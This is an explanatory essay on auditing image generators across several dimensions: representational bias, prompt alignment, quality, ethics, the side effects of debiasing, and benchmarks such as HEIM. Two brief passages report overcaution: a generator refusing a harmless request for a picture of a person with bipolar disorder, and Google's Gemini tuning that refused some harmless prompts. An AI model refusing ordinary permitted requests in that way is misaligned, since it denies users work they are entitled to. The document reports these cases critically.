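# Auditing generative AI on several dimensions at once: representation, alignment, quality and ethics

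## What a representation audit measures, and what else an audit can cover

A generative model, such as the chatbot ChatGPT or the image generator Stable Diffusion, is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. It learns to do this from a very large collection of examples, and it has a random element, so the same prompt usually gives a different output each time. Many researchers who audit image generators count how many of the people shown look like men or women, or how many have light or dark skin. This is called a representation audit, and it measures representational bias, which is a skew, relative to a stated target, in how often or in what roles a model's outputs show members of social groups. An audit can also cover much else, including whether an image matches the prompt, how well made it is, and whether it is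 toxic or copies someone's work.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) traces the skew through the parts of an image generator. An encoder turns the words of the prompt into numbers, and if its training text mostly associated "doctor" with men, the skew is present before any drawing starts. A second network, which draws the image, approximates the distribution of its training images and often exaggerates it by favouring the most probable kind of person. A compression step may also lose details that were rare in the training data, such as certain skin tones. The model can therefore produce a range of doctors, some far more probable than others, and a representation audit estimates that distribution from the images the model generates.

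### Evaluation, benchmark, audit

"Evaluation" is the broadest of these three terms, which people often use interchangeably. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies it to any systematic assessment of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour, safety or effects. A benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of test items, typically scored automatically, to compare models. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) points out that a benchmark's results hold for its own items and may not generalise.

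*AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an assessment in which someone outside the team that built the system judges a concrete target against expectations that the auditor spells out, with the open or implied aim of holding somebody accountable. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) adopts this definition and stresses that, beyond the performance analysis, the audited organisation has to face consequences or act on the outcome. Otherwise, the word "audited" can lend credibility to a bad system. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for any formalised evaluation process, and includes developers' reports on their own models.

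Academic studies of image generators are often independent and specify both a model and what is expected of it, but no developer is obliged to answer for the results. I would call them audits in method, though whether they have the effect of an audit depends on who uses the findings.

### The steps of a representation audit

In a representation audit, the auditor writes prompts that mention a person but no gender or ethnicity, generates many images from each, labels the people in them, and compares each group's share with a target. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, did this for four generations of Stable Diffusion and 20 occupations. They used five neutral wordings per occupation, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and had each model generate 20 images from each wording. This produced 100 images of each occupation from each model, and 8,000 in all.

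An audit needs to test several wordings of a prompt because small changes can alter the result substantially. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial generators four phrases that most people would treat as synonyms. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed men in 99.2% of its images for "a human being" but in 27.5% for "someone". For each of the four phrases, at least 86% of the images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image showed women.

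The number of images matters because each one is a random draw. If a share p comes from n independent images, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a share of one half, 100 images give a margin of 9.8 percentage points. Ten images, the number per occupation and prompt in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), give a margin of about 31 points, so that study's figure of 50% women among one model's chief executives could easily have come from a strong skew in either direction. The formula accounts only for random variation between images from the chosen prompts, not for the choice of prompts, which changed the share of men by more than 70 points for GPT Image 1.5.

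Gupta and Brown then labelled every image with DeepFace, a face-analysis library that classifies each face as "Man" or "Woman". The label records perceived gender, since a synthetic face has no gender identity, and androgynous faces also get one of the two labels. One of the two authors checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. A check that small is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Errors at that rate would not overturn a result such as 97% male programmers, but they could matter for occupations near 50%, and the authors flag 16 of their 80 model-occupation pairs as too close to 50% to settle.

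Skin tone takes more work to measure, because warm lighting changes the colour of a pixel. Balestri first corrected the colours of each image, using the brightest background pixels as the reference for white. Software then located the face and masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. An algorithm grouped the remaining pixels into four clusters by colour, and a weighted average of the largest clusters represented the person's skin. That colour was then matched to the nearest tone on published scales, including the ten-step Monk scale. Even so, blush on the cheeks made some women measure as darker. The skin-tone measurements also did not always match the race labels. Gemini's figures measured darker on average than GPT's, yet DeepFace classed about 96% of Gemini's figures as white.

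Counting faces is only one way to measure gender bias. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two others in its catalogue of published methods. One compares the images' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them, and can detect gendered backgrounds and objects that a face classifier misses. The other runs the images through another task, such as detecting sexual content, and checks whether the results differ between men and women.

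### The choice of target

Suppose an auditor generates 100 images of "a doctor" and the classifier labels 80 of the figures as men and 20 as women. The gap is the share of women in the images minus the share in the target. If the target is 50% women, the gap is 20 − 50 = −30 percentage points.

A target based on the workforce needs actual workforce data. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), women made up 39.2% of active physicians in the United States in 2025. With that target, the gap shrinks to −19.2 points. But the right figure depends on the user's country. The OECD, which compiles statistics mostly on richer countries, reports that women made up over 70% of doctors in the Baltic states in 2023 and around 25% in Japan and Korea. Specialty matters as well, since an image of a doctor might well show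 a surgeon.

| Target | Women in the target | Gap for images with 20% women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −30 points |
| US physicians, 2025 | 39.2% | −19.2 points |
| Doctors in the Baltic states, 2023 | over 70% | more than 50 points short |
| Doctors in Japan and Korea, 2023 | around 25% | about −5 points |
| US orthopaedic surgeons, 2025 | 7.0% | +13 points |

If 20 of 100 images show women, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The same images therefore show a severe shortage of women by the Baltic standard, no detectable shortage by the Japanese standard, and too many women if the reference group is American orthopaedic surgeons.

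This happens with real models too. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model in Gupta and Brown's study, produced 65% women for "nurse". That is 15 percentage points above the 50:50 target but 22 below the share in the American workforce, where 87% of nurses are women. Moving the output closer to 50:50 would therefore take it further from the workforce share.

The way an auditor averages the gaps can matter as much as the target. Gupta and Brown's average distance from 50:50 is about the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (28.9 points) and the much newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (29.1), but their average gap to the workforce clearly improves, from −27.1 to −20.4 points. The difference comes from the signs rather than the change of target, since the workforce shares of the 20 occupations average almost exactly 50%. The first measure drops the minus sign before averaging, while the second keeps it,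 so an occupation with too many women offsets one with too few.

Prompts can be hard to match to official statistics. For "cleaner", the American figures separate janitors (about 29% women) from maids and housekeepers (about 89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The models underrepresented women by any of these figures, since only 8–20% of the cleaners they depicted were women.

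Equal shares are an appealing target when the prompt gives no hint of gender, but they ignore who does the job. Workforce shares account for that, though they treat past exclusion as the standard and apply one country's labour market to users everywhere. Smith and colleagues found that researchers mostly don't justify their targets, and they ask authors to explain their choice and its trade-offs. Reporting the gap against both targets would help and takes no extra work.

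Choosing a target also does not determine how large a gap is acceptable. Smith and colleagues use the term "threshold fairness" only for studies that add a pass-or-fail rule, and they found few. They cite an earlier study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the American workforce share. A rule that strict needs large samples. Even reducing the margin of error to five points takes about 385 images per occupation, nearly four times as many as Gupta and Brown generated.

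### Three kinds of harm

A skew can matter for different reasons, depending on the harm expected from it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of harm, three of which come up often in work on bias. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes social groups, demeans them or leaves them out. Allocative harm concerns who gets opportunities, resources or information. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others.

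The 80 male doctors may be a case of representational harm. Allocative harm would require a further step, such as a medical school filling its recruitment brochure with such images and then drawing fewer applications from women. Luna and colleagues treat this kind of harm as dependent on how people use the images. More generally, they treat harms as hypotheses to test in a given setting, because a skewed number does not by itself establish that anyone was hurt. I think this is the right way to read a representation score.

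An auditor has to measure quality-of-service harm separately, by checking whether each image matches its request and then comparing the results by group. Luna and colleagues' examples include a request for a woman doctor that returns a female nurse, and a request for a female teacher with "no smile" that returns a smiling woman. If such failures happen more often with women than with men, the model gives worse service to people who want pictures of women. A model could have this fault even if it showed exactly 50% women under neutral prompts.

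### The other dimensions

A dimension, which some papers call an aspect, is one property that an audit scores, such as representation. HEIM, a 2023 benchmark for image generators, scores twelve dimensions.

Prompt alignment is how well an output matches what the user asked for. If the prompt is "a doctor on a red bicycle" and the bicycle comes out blue, the image is less aligned with the prompt, regardless of the doctor's apparent gender or race. Auditors can measure alignment with human judges or with a learned scorer, which is a model trained to rate outputs. The scorer may have its own demographic skews.

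Value alignment is how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values. If a user asks for a realistic photograph of a named politician taking a bribe that never happened, a convincing picture would have excellent prompt alignment because it shows what the user asked for, but poor value alignment. A refusal would have good value alignment and poor prompt alignment. The literature calls both "alignment", sometimes within one paper. Smith and colleagues' survey of image generators lists prompt alignment among the things a model should do equally well for every group, and elsewhere uses "alignment" to mean conformity with fairness norms. Readers therefore need to know which kind an "alignment score" measures before comparing it with other scores.

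Quality means realism and freedom from defects in an image, and accuracy and clarity in a text. An image of a doctor with six fingers, for example, would score lower.

Auditors score the ethics dimensions because they concern harm or rights. Toxicity covers, for example, a sexualised picture produced from an innocent prompt. Privacy covers an output that reveals a real person's medical details, and originality covers a near-copy of a living artist's painting. Environmental impact might be measured by the electricity used to generate a thousand images, and labour practices by the pay and conditions of the people who labelled the training data. Auditors can't assess these last two from the output.

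Representation differs from most of these in one basic respect: it belongs to a set of outputs. A single image of a male doctor is neither skewed nor balanced. The same image can have a blue bicycle or six fingers, and one look is enough to find out. (There are borderline cases. A crowd scene has a composition of its own, and a single image can demean someone.)

A set of outputs can have the right total for each attribute but still combine the attributes wrongly. Half the people in a batch might be women and half might have dark skin, without one dark-skinned woman among them. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a related problem in language models that they had steered to answer a values survey as members of particular groups would. Fine-tuning, or further training on text by members of the group, brought the answers to single questions closer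 to those of real respondents. Telling the model whom to imitate did slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, but neither method matched the human pattern.

Measuring representation takes more images per prompt than measuring prompt alignment or quality, so it determines the audit's sample size. Twenty prompts with one image each can give a rough idea of alignment and quality, but they cannot show what the model does by default with any one prompt. A hundred images per prompt can be used to measure all three.

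## Why a representation score alone can mislead

Developers use audit scores to compare models and to check whether a fix has worked, so a property missing from the audit can get worse without anyone noticing. The argument for measuring other dimensions alongside representation has three premises:

1. An image generator can do serious harm while its demographic shares stay on target.
2. A change that improves the representation score can worsen another score.
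3. Some prompts call for a particular kind of person, and showing a wider range of people is then a mistake.

The first premise alone implies that a representation score is incomplete. If the other two also hold, a developer who tries to improve only that score can raise it while making the model worse.

### Harms that leave the shares unchanged

Suppose a model generates 100 images of "a doctor", 50 of women and 50 of men, which exactly meets a target of equal shares. The women might still wear revealing clothes while the men wear white coats. Luna and colleagues call this a dignitary harm, meaning that the images demean or objectify the people in them.

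The survey by Smith and colleagues contains more examples of failures that a representation score can miss. When one user asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder, the system replied that the request might not follow its content policy. A refusal produces no image, so the score doesn't count it. Generators have also responded to "boy feeding woman" with a picture of a woman feeding a boy, which still contains one male and one female, as requested. Other pictures combined white torsos with Black limbs, and a classifier that examines only the face would still assign each figure to one race.

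Counting people is nevertheless the most common method in research on gender bias. Of the 38 methods that Luna and colleagues catalogued, 28 begin by predicting the gender of the people shown, three compare embeddings, and seven test the images in some other way, such as checking them against the prompt. The catalogue covers only gender-bias research, so it does not show how often auditors check other dimensions.

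Dimensions such as representation and sexual content affect one another, so it is better to measure them on the same model, and where possible on the same images, than to audit each one separately.

### Side effects of correcting a skew

"Debiasing" refers to changes to a model or its prompts that are meant to reduce a skew. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) tested several debiasing methods on two openly available generators, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They generated 4,500 images for each combination of method and model, using prompts that covered 30 occupations and asked for two, three or four people.

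One of the methods, Embedding Arithmetic, edits the list of numbers that the model converts a prompt into. It takes the numbers for a prompt such as "a photo of an Asian nurse", subtracts those for "a photo of a nurse", and averages the difference over many professions. Adding this average to the numbers for a neutral prompt shifts the whole image towards the group named in the first prompt.

The first measure in the test is the racial imbalance across all the faces, using four racial groups:

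imbalance = the largest value, over the four groups, of |share − 1/4| ÷ (1 − 1/4)

A score of 0 means each group has 25% of the faces, and 1 means one group has all of them. The second measure describes the mix of people within each picture, from 0 if everyone has the same combination of race and gender to 1 if everyone has a different one. The test also includes two learned scorers, one for prompt alignment and one for how attractive an image is.

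| Model | Method | Racial imbalance | Diversity within a picture | Prompt alignment | Change in aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Dev | None | 0.748 | 0.524 | 0.321 | – |
| FLUX.1-Dev | Embedding Arithmetic | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.236 | +0.336 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | Per-person steering | 0.299 | 0.794 | 0.318 | 0.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None | 0.615 | 0.549 | 0.325 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Embedding Arithmetic | 0.069 | 0.319 | 0.323 | +0.163 |
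| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Per-person steering | 0.306 | 0.832 | 0.324 | −0.037 |

An imbalance of 0.748 means that about 81% of the faces belonged to one racial group. Embedding Arithmetic cut the imbalance to 0.079, which puts every group within about six percentage points of 25%. By this measure, the skew nearly disappeared, but the people within each picture became more alike because the method applies the same shift to all of them. The score doesn't detect this, since a batch can have perfect totals even when a quarter of its pictures show only white people, another quarter only Black people, and so on.

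With Embedding Arithmetic, prompt alignment fell sharply on FLUX and hardly at all on Stable Diffusion, while the aesthetic score rose on both. Human judgments didn't match the aesthetic score. In a study with 65 sessions, raters preferred pictures from per-person steering to those from Embedding Arithmetic in 76% of judgments, and found them a better match to the prompt in 89%. Adding a second dimension to an audit therefore does not guarantee that the auditor will notice the damage, since an audit of only representation and aesthetic score would have shown Embedding Arithmetic improving both.

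Per-person steering, the authors' own method, locates the people while the image is still forming, gives each a randomly chosen combination of race and gender, and steers each region of the picture separately. Prompt alignment and the aesthetic score stay close to their original levels, but more racial imbalance remains. The method also takes 14.6 seconds instead of 7.8 for a picture of three people, and it redistributes gender and race even when the prompt is "four male doctors".

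The debiasing method from *FairImagen* (2025) had milder effects in the same test. It reduced racial imbalance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.615 to 0.385 and barely changed prompt alignment or the mix within a picture. On FLUX, however, it hardly changed the imbalance. *FairImagen* reports that stronger debiasing can also alter the background and style.

Other researchers have found different side effects of reducing bias. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "face of successful man with his house" and showed that earlier methods changed the house along with the man's race. That could introduce a new stereotype if, for example, Black men ended up with smaller houses. *LightFair* (2025) compared methods on two old versions of Stable Diffusion. One form of fine-tuning brought the group shares closer together but widened the gap in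 image quality between the groups, which is a quality-of-service harm. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) reports that balancing gender can reduce age diversity. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) reports that two earlier methods reduced bias but worsened image quality and prompt alignment.

Each of these papers proposes a new method, which gave its authors a reason to look for faults in older ones. The papers also report that their methods avoid much of the damage. I read this as evidence that the losses come largely from particular techniques and are not an inevitable result of improving fairness. An auditor still needs the other scores to tell a good technique from a bad one.

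### Pareto fronts

A researcher can find out whether a loss is avoidable by trying many settings and seeing which combinations of scores are achievable. Suppose setting A scores 90 for prompt alignment and 40 for diversity, B scores 80 and 60, and C scores 75 and 55. B scores higher than C on both, so there is no reason to choose C if only these two properties matter. Moving from A to B, however, increases diversity but reduces prompt alignment.

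A and B form the Pareto front. An option is on the front if no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The front covers only options that someone has tried, and a new technique can move it.

Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, drew such fronts for seven generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. They varied four settings, although not every model has all four:

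- the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image
- filtering, which keeps only the images that a learned scorer rates as closest to the prompt
- the number of similar images that the model looks up in a database before it generates a new one
- the compression rate, which controls how much detail the model receives from an input picture

Consistency, the paper's term for prompt alignment, was measured by having one model write questions about the prompt and another answer them from the image. Realism was measured as similarity to real photographs. Diversity, in its simplest version, was how different the images from a single prompt looked.

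Consistency and realism generally rose together while diversity fell. The guidance scale had a large effect. In most models, the largest gain in consistency came when the scale rose from 1.01 to 3, and realism usually stopped improving beyond 7.5. Filtering had a similar but weaker effect, and the number of retrieved images made little difference. Stronger compression increased diversity with only a small loss of consistency, but made the images less realistic.

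The models differed in the same way. Stable Diffusion XL had the highest consistency of the text-only generators, while the older versions 1.5 and 2.1 produced more varied images. Astolfi and colleagues conclude that no model is best and that the choice should depend on the use. HEIM, which covers twelve dimensions, also found no overall winner.

"Diversity" here means visual variety. Ten pictures of male surgeons could score well if the rooms and camera angles differed enough, so the main results are only indirect evidence about gender or race. A second experiment, more relevant to representation, used prompts that combined 27 everyday objects with six world regions, such as a car in Africa. As the settings increasingly favoured realism over diversity, the differences between regions grew, and Africa and West Asia had the worst combinations of realism and diversity. These models are now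 old, but the experiment shows how a developer could increase a geographical disparity while trying only to make pictures more realistic.

### When a wider range of people is a mistake

In February 2024 Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot, and about three weeks later Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes historically inaccurate pictures that showed people of various ethnicities and often left out white people. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, mention racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes.

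In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature, which ran on its Imagen 2 model, to show a range of people. Its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly call for particular people, such as those about a specific historical setting. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

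An auditor who used only neutral prompts such as "someone walking a dog" could have recorded this tuning as an improvement, and the refusals would have left no images to count. Raghavan does not describe Google's pre-launch tests, so the post is not evidence that a narrow audit caused the failure. Google's *New in Gemini*, which announced in August 2024 that pictures of people would return with Imagen 3, mentions improved evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs.

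The same year, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of error in DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, while Gemini's pictures of people were still unavailable. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 fact-checked cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each case lists a historical event, a group of participants, the races or genders present in that group, and the most common one. GPT-4o proposed the events and took the facts from Wikipedia passages. Two volunteers checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

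For each case, the generator was asked for a picture of the participants' faces. A classifier called FairFace found the faces and assigned each one to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders. Suppose that everyone at an event was white and that the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes white people and correctly omits four groups that were absent from the event, so its involved-group accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. Its diversity divergence, for which zero is the best value, is the number of groups shown minus the number present at the event, divided by seven: (3 − 1)/7, or 29%.

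Wan and colleagues then added a request for diversity to the prompt, using two different wordings. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The other added the condition that anyone could have the role, whatever their race or skin colour. DALL-E 3's race results were as follows:

| Prompt | Involved-group accuracy | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity request | 64.90% | 18.98% |
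| "Diverse groups" wording | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| "Anyone can" wording | 56.39% | 31.01% |
| "Diverse groups" wording plus retrieved facts | 68.55% | 14.95% |
| "Anyone can" wording plus retrieved facts | 69.46% | 14.40% |

The average picture showed about 1.3 racial groups too many even without a diversity request. Adding the request, in either wording, raised the excess to about two groups and lowered accuracy by roughly eight points. An auditor who only rewarded a wider range of people would have scored the less accurate pictures higher.

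The last two rows show that this loss is avoidable. A language model read Wikipedia passages about the event and added factual instructions to the prompt, alongside the diversity request. Accuracy then ended up higher than it was originally, and divergence lower. This gain may be overstated, because the fix used the same kind of Wikipedia search as the benchmark's answer key. When the language model relied on its own knowledge instead, accuracy was 66.09% with the first wording, which is above the original level, and 60.89% with the second, which is below it. All the cases are historical, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt such as "a doctor" would still produce a wide range of people after the fix.

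The gender results are less reliable. Two rows in the paper's results table, one for each generator, have the same four numbers, which may be a copying error. The paper's headline figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence, matches the average of DALL-E 3's four increases, so it includes one of the doubtful rows. The two race increases alone average about 57%.

Friedrich and colleagues ran a related test on newer generators. Of their 60 prompts, 20 leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", and 40 imply a specific one, such as "pope" or "samurai". They measured precision, the share of the groups shown that fit the prompt, and recall, the share of the fitting groups that appear. For gender, a model that shows both men and women for "pope" has a precision of one half, while a model that shows only men for "farmer" has perfect precision but a recall of one half.

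Nearly all the models, including Imagen 3, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, had high precision, meaning they rarely showed the wrong people. Most had poor recall, meaning they often showed too narrow a range. On this small set of prompts, too little diversity was still more common than misplaced diversity in 2025. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the highest recall and more misplaced diversity. It also had the best combined score, which gives the two kinds of error equal weight, though a publisher of history textbooks might weight them differently. When a language model determined which attributes each prompt left open and rewrote the prompt accordingly, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored higher than Firefly on both precision and recall.

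### What people check when they audit images

Auditors who can choose their own criteria often look beyond who appears in the images. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) observed 20 students and four expert auditors auditing Stable Diffusion XL. Each participant began with an assigned prompt, such as "a couple on their wedding day", and could then write others on the same topic. The program, also called Vipera, sorts images by any criterion the auditor enters and charts the counts. It also displays a diagram of the objects in the images and suggests further criteria and prompts.

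Almost all the participants paid a lot of attention to quality, noting distorted faces, missing detail and dishes floating in the air. They also commonly checked whether the pictures matched the prompt, common sense and their own intentions. One complained that a picture contained no athletes, and another found a hand with six fingers. Many looked at diversity across several images, including racial bias, which the researchers classified as an aspect of quality.

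The researchers' categories include nothing on privacy, copied work or energy use. A person can't see energy use in a picture and may not recognise a copy, so what people notice is a poor guide to the full list of dimensions. The study is also limited as evidence of what people would check on their own, because the researchers chose the starting prompts to bring out both biases and quality problems.

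### The case for depth

The opposing view is that auditors should examine representation thoroughly rather than as one item on a list, because a longer list can draw attention away from bias. In the Vipera study, participants used more criteria when the program offered more guidance, but they bookmarked fewer findings per prompt (0.8 in the full version, compared with 1.2 in the basic one). One participant commented on racial diversity while using the basic version. With more guidance, the same person also reported that blankets had certain colours and that every picture showed its subject from the front.

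This evidence is only suggestive, because everyone used the basic version first and the full version last, when there was less left to find, and because a bookmark is a rough measure of insight. The study shows more clearly that each extra measure also needs checking. Many participants noticed mistakes in the automatic labels, but only about half of them tried to do anything about it, and many ended up trusting wrong results.

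Auditing more dimensions can also leave fewer images for measuring representation. With 2,000 images, an auditor can test 20 occupations with 100 images each, for a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at a share of one half. Spending half of those images on separate prompts for toxicity and copying would increase the margin to about 14 points. Prompt alignment and quality need no extra images. If the audit combines its scores into a single total, excellent image quality may offset a severe skew in representation, depending on the weights.

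The argument from context is more fundamental. Luna and colleagues hold that the same gender skew can matter a great deal or very little depending on where people use the images. They turn this idea into THUMB cards, which are templates for planning and documenting an audit of gender bias. Each card describes a setting, how bias might appear there, which harms might follow and how to test for them. Their three examples correspond to risk levels in the European Union's AI Act:

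- **Police sketches (high risk).** A witness's description that doesn't mention gender may produce a man by default, and the sketch could influence an investigation. The card calls for gender counts, comparisons of embeddings and tests in further tasks, all repeated with different random draws and wordings.
- **Media and health campaigns (limited risk).** Large audiences see these pictures, so the auditor starts with gender counts and adds tests for stereotypes, sexualised images and unequal prompt alignment.
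- **Classroom and game illustrations (minimal risk).** A light check of gender counts is the starting point, and the auditor adds other tests if the use calls for them.

On this view, a police force would learn more from thoroughly testing how a generator draws suspects than from a dozen general scores. Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the cards as a complete audit procedure, and the examples cover only gender.

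### What each side can concede

Supporters of broad audits can concede that representation needs its own sample size, and that measuring other dimensions should not reduce the number of images used for it. They can also choose which dimensions to audit based on the intended use. Electricity per image matters to a company that generates millions of advertisements, but hardly at all to a police artist who needs one sketch.

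Even an audit of gender bias alone must cover several dimensions to be thorough. According to the THUMB card for police sketches, auditors should compare prompt alignment for men and women and look for humiliating or sexualised images. These checks measure prompt alignment and toxicity by gender.

An auditor who only wants to describe a model's defaults can reasonably measure only representation. Once a developer says a skew is fixed, someone also needs to check prompt alignment, quality for each group, and prompts that call for particular people, because earlier fixes have caused damage in all three areas.

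The remaining disagreement is about dimensions less closely linked to representation. Per-person steering nearly doubled the time needed to generate a picture of three people, so auditors of debiasing have a reason to measure energy use too. None of the debiasing results above concern privacy or the copying of artists' work, so the case for including those two rests on how serious the harms are.

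## The twelve-aspect benchmark for image generators and what followed it

In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, tested 26 image generators on a single benchmark, HEIM. Its twelve dimensions include representation, prompt alignment, quality and toxicity. By their count, earlier researchers had covered only 11% of the possible pairings of a model with a dimension, and six of the dimensions had no results for these models. The models HEIM tested are now obsolete, but its design is still a good guide to how a joint audit works.

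### The design

HEIM adapts Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a 2022 benchmark from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Many language benchmarks at the time reported only accuracy. HELM has seven metrics:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness to small changes in the prompt, such as typos
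- fairness, or whether accuracy holds up when the dialect or the people mentioned change
- bias, such as stereotypes and unequal mentions of social groups
- toxicity
- efficiency, such as running time

HELM applied as many of its seven metrics as possible to the same tasks, so readers could see a model's strengths and weaknesses in one place.

Lee and colleagues divide each HEIM test of an image generator into four parts. The aspect is the dimension being tested, such as toxicity. The scenario is a set of prompts representing one use, such as logo design. The adaptation is how the tester runs the model, which usually means entering the prompt unchanged. The metric turns the resulting images into a number. HEIM has 62 scenarios, counting sub-scenarios, and 25 metrics.

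| Aspect | What it covers | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Match between image and prompt | Human rating, CLIPScore |
| Quality | Resemblance to a real photograph | Human rating, Fréchet Inception Distance |
| Aesthetics | Visual appeal | Human rating, learned scorer |
| Originality | Novelty and signs of copying | Human rating, watermark detector |
| Reasoning | Objects, counts and positions | Object detector, human rating, CLIPScore |
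| Knowledge | Real people, places and things | Human rating, CLIPScore |
| Bias | Gender and skin tone of the people shown | Distance from equal shares |
| Toxicity | Sexual, violent or otherwise inappropriate images | Automatic detectors |
| Fairness | Effect of changing gender or dialect in the prompt | Change in alignment |
| Robustness | Effect of typos | Change in alignment |
| Multilinguality | Effect of translating the prompt | Change in alignment |
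| Efficiency | Speed | Time per image |

In this scheme, "alignment" always means prompt alignment, "bias" means representational bias, and "fairness" is close to "quality of service" as used in the literature on harms. The scheme omits privacy and labour practices. Lee and colleagues measure time rather than energy use, and acknowledge that it is only a proxy.

Six of the twelve aspects (alignment, reasoning, knowledge, fairness, robustness and multilinguality) depend at least partly on prompt alignment scores. The twelve results are therefore not fully independent, which may help explain why alignment and reasoning rose together. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Image Generation*, criticise this reuse of one metric because a gain in one ability can hide a loss in another.

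### One set of captions through the pipeline

MS-COCO is a public collection of everyday photographs with captions, and HEIM uses the captions as prompts. One of them is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building".

The benchmark measures quality by generating one image from each of 30,000 randomly chosen captions and comparing the set with the real photographs. It measures prompt alignment with an automatic scorer and with human raters recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each rater sees an image with its caption and picks one of five answers, from "Does not match at all" to "Matches exactly". At least five people rate each image, and each human-rated aspect has at least 100 images. For realism, raters judge 100 real and 100 generated pictures, mixed together. The efficiency score is based on how long the model takes.

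The testers then alter the captions. Adding "pencil sketch" to the bus caption tests aesthetics in a particular style. Changing "man" to "woman" in a caption about people staring at a motorcyclist, or replacing words with African American English equivalents, tests fairness. Misspellings and extra spaces test robustness, and machine translation into Chinese, Hindi and Spanish tests multilinguality. If a model averages 4.00 out of 5 for alignment on the original captions and 3.75 on the dialect versions, it has a fairness gap of 0.25. Lee and colleagues report a drop of that size for Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on art.

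These captions are used for seven of the twelve aspects. Bias, toxicity, originality, reasoning and knowledge have their own prompts, so HEIM combines these dimensions for each model but not for each image. For example, it can show that a model follows prompts well and depicts too few women, but not whether the pictures of women are also the ones that miss the prompt.

### CLIPScore and Fréchet Inception Distance

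CLIPScore is an automatic measure of prompt alignment. It uses CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, which converts a caption into one list of numbers, c, and an image into another, v. Training pushes the lists for matching pairs to point in similar directions. The score measures the angle between them:

cos(c, v) = (c · v) ÷ (‖c‖ × ‖v‖)

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

A cosine similarity of 0.30 gives a CLIPScore of 0.75. Many papers leave out the 2.5 multiplier and report 0.30 for the same image, so readers need to know which version each paper uses before comparing scores.

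CLIPScore's main weakness is that CLIP compresses a whole caption into one list of numbers and loses much of its structure. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "bag of words". HEIM's reasoning prompts include "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", which contain the same words, so CLIPScore may barely distinguish a right picture from a wrong one. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that the score is poor at counting objects. CLIP also has demographic biases.

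Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. A network called Inception, originally trained to recognise objects, converts each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the averages of the two batches, μᵣ for real and μg for generated, and their covariances, Σᵣ and Σg, which describe how the numbers vary and move together:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μg‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σg − 2(ΣᵣΣg)^½)

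Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When a single number describes each image, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 6 and 1, the FID is 1² + 1² = 2. A lower FID is better, and a perfect match scores 0.

The second part of the formula penalises a model whose images vary too little, even if its average is right. But FID doesn't use the prompts, so shuffling the images so that every picture had the wrong caption wouldn't change the score. Like a representation score, FID describes a whole batch and can't identify individual bad pictures.

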